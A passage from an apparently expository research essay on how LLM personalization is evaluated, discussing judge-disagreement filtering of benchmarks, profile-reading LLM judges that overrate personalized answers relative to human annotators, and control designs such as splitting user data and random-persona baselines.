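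Ryan and colleagues filtered SynthesizeMe's benchmark to keep only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed, and took the disagreement as a sign that the pairs were matters of opinion. If the judges split three to two on a pair, either 60% or 40% of them are right, so the panel's average accuracy on a test made up of such pairs must lie between 40% and 60%, however well the same judges do on ordinary pairs. The Llama judges without user data scored 52% to 57% on the filtered benchmark, about what one would expect from this arithmetic alone if they resemble the panel.

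Disagreement between judges doesn't show that a pair requires information about the user. The global reward model that Ryan and colleagues trained on the 70-billion-parameter Llama predicted 71% of the filtered Chatbot Arena choices without information about who made them. The filter also removes pairs on which all five judges agreed with one another but not with the user. The user's taste may be most unusual on those pairs, and the user's history most valuable, so the filter could make personalization look either more or less useful.

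Filtering helps a researcher who wants to compare two informed systems. In the example above, most of the items kept depend on personal taste, so the researcher learns more from those 260 items than from a random 260. Defenders of filtering usually argue that the remaining items need personalization and that easy items would hide a real effect. This argument is weaker for a comparison with the uninformed baseline, and it doesn't help an operator who wants to know how often personalization will matter, because the operator's users will also ask easy questions.

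### Judges that read the profile

When a language model judges free-form answers, it often reads the same profile as the personalized system. An answer can then easily look suitable by mentioning something from the profile, which only a system that has the profile can do reliably.

Some benchmarks explicitly score whether a response refers to the user's history. *PRAGMA* (2026) tests whether a chatbot makes good use of long conversation histories. For one type of query, its judge computes the share of the listed history items that the response explicitly refers to. This score is auxiliary, and the main criterion is whether the response points out a conflict between the query and the user's past experience. Still, a system without the history will score close to zero on the auxiliary score, however good its advice is. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*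 treats much the same behavior as a risk, listing references to personal information in unnecessary contexts among the side effects of personalization.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on such judges. It uses 550 conversations by 50 users from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treats each IP address as one user. Llama 3.3 70B listed facts and preferences that the conversations seemed to reveal about each user. Three people recruited online then checked whether these attributes were justified and which ones should affect the answers to a set of new prompts.

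For the final stage, the researchers used only attributes that at least two of the three annotators had considered relevant. Five language models wrote answers with and without these attributes. The same three annotators saw the two answers in random order, along with the user's attributes. For each attribute, they gave a rating from 1 (strong preference for the generic answer) to 5 (strong preference for the personalized one). They gave 1,101 ratings across 80 pairs of answers. The five models also served as judges.

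| Judge | Mean rating (3 = no preference) | Rank correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

People rated the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, including ties. Their mean rating was slightly above the midpoint, so on average they saw only a small benefit from personalization. The model judges put that benefit, measured from the midpoint, at 2.3 to 5.8 times the human figure. The human annotators could read the user's attributes too, so the generic answers faced the same disadvantage with both kinds of judge. The models' higher ratings therefore come from how they judge rather than from access to the attributes.

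A judge can exaggerate the benefit of personalization and still be fairly good at telling which personalized answers are better. Llama gives by far the highest ratings on average, and its ratings also correlate best with people's, at 0.38. The annotators' own ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33, so a fourth annotator would be expected to correlate with the average of the other three at roughly 0.44. The best model judges are therefore only somewhat worse than an extra person. Their more serious fault is that they exaggerate the benefit, which favors the informed system in any comparison with an uninformed one.

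Zhang, Liu and August suspected that judges were rewarding phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", so they used GPT-5.4 to flag answers that mentioned an attribute explicitly. Several of the open-weight judges rated these answers higher than answers without explicit mentions. Annotators rated them only 0.03 points higher, GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, and Claude rated them 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions more as judges, although five models are too few to establish a pattern.

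Explicit mentions cannot explain all of the inflation, because GPT-5.4 and Claude did not reward them yet still rated the personalized answers higher than people did. A judge given a list of the user's attributes may also favor subtler signs of them, such as an example from the user's profession. The choice of judge can also change the measured difference between methods. A plain model with the profile in its prompt may mention the user's details more often than a method that adjusts the model's internal activations. An open-weight judge would then favor the plain model, while Claude would favor the other method.

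The profile can be wrong, and a system and a judge that both use it will share its errors. The share of attributes that the annotators flagged as problematic was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. More than half of the flagged attributes were overgeneralizations, such as inferring from one translation request that someone "is learning French". If a system then works French vocabulary into its answers for that person, a judge with the same profile may give it credit, even though the user would probably be puzzled.

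The models also labeled 40% to 60% of attributes as relevant to a given prompt, compared with about 20% for the annotators. Because the researchers removed the irrelevant attributes before the final stage, their result probably overstates the benefit of personalization. A deployed system would have to choose the attributes itself and would probably use too many.

The study's three annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and the actual users might have valued the personalized answers more or found them more intrusive. The study also provides little evidence about which model personalizes best, because its 80 pairs were spread over five models. But annotators working from a list of a user's attributes are in much the same position as a language-model judge, so comparing the two is informative.

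Dong, Hu and Collier questioned such judges in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). Ryan and colleagues later used that paper's prompt for the Llama judges that read PRISM users' demographics, and those judges did only a little better than guessing. The filter makes them look worse than they would on ordinary pairs, but a judge that can barely predict a person's choices is still a poor substitute for that person.

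### Fairer tests

The most convincing remedy is to have users rate the answers themselves, as in the PReF and UserAlign trials. Users don't need a profile to judge an answer, and they can reject one that fits their description but doesn't help them. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (Language Interaction Lab, 2026), a post by the *Re-Centering Humans* researchers, concludes that knowing what makes a response better for someone "probably requires asking you". However, each new method needs fresh ratings, ideally from the same people, and a trial with a few dozen volunteers can detect only large effects.

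Researchers can reuse existing texts that people wrote, as in Pref-LaMP, or choices they made for their own reasons, as in PRIME, so the answers aren't invented by a model from a profile. But a research paper could have several good titles, and only one would get full credit if scored by word overlap with the original title. This approach is also hard to apply to ordinary chatbot use, because people rarely write out the answer they hope to receive.

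Filtered benchmarks have an easier fix, which is to report scores on all the items next to scores on the filtered ones. This takes only some extra computing time and lets readers see how much of a method's lead depends on the selection. It doesn't help with a biased judge or with answers that a model derived from a profile.

When a language model is the judge, researchers can split what they know about each user, giving one part to the systems and keeping the other for the judge. Neither system then sees the grading criteria. The informed system still has an advantage if its part helps predict the judge's part, but the test is supposed to measure that ability. PRISM allows this split because it includes both people's stated wishes and their choices between answers. Ryan and colleagues used the split to check personas they had written from users' choices, having GPT-4o-mini decide whether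 each persona strongly matched the same user's stated wishes.

With personas written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the judge found a strong match 56.1% of the time. When Ryan and colleagues paired personas with randomly chosen users, the judge still found a strong match in 46% to 47% of cases. Information specific to the user therefore accounted for only about 9 points of the score, and almost any persona would have received the rest. The same control would work for judges of chatbot answers. If personalized answers beat generic ones by nearly as much when the judge reads another user's profile, the judge is mostly rewarding answers for looking personal.
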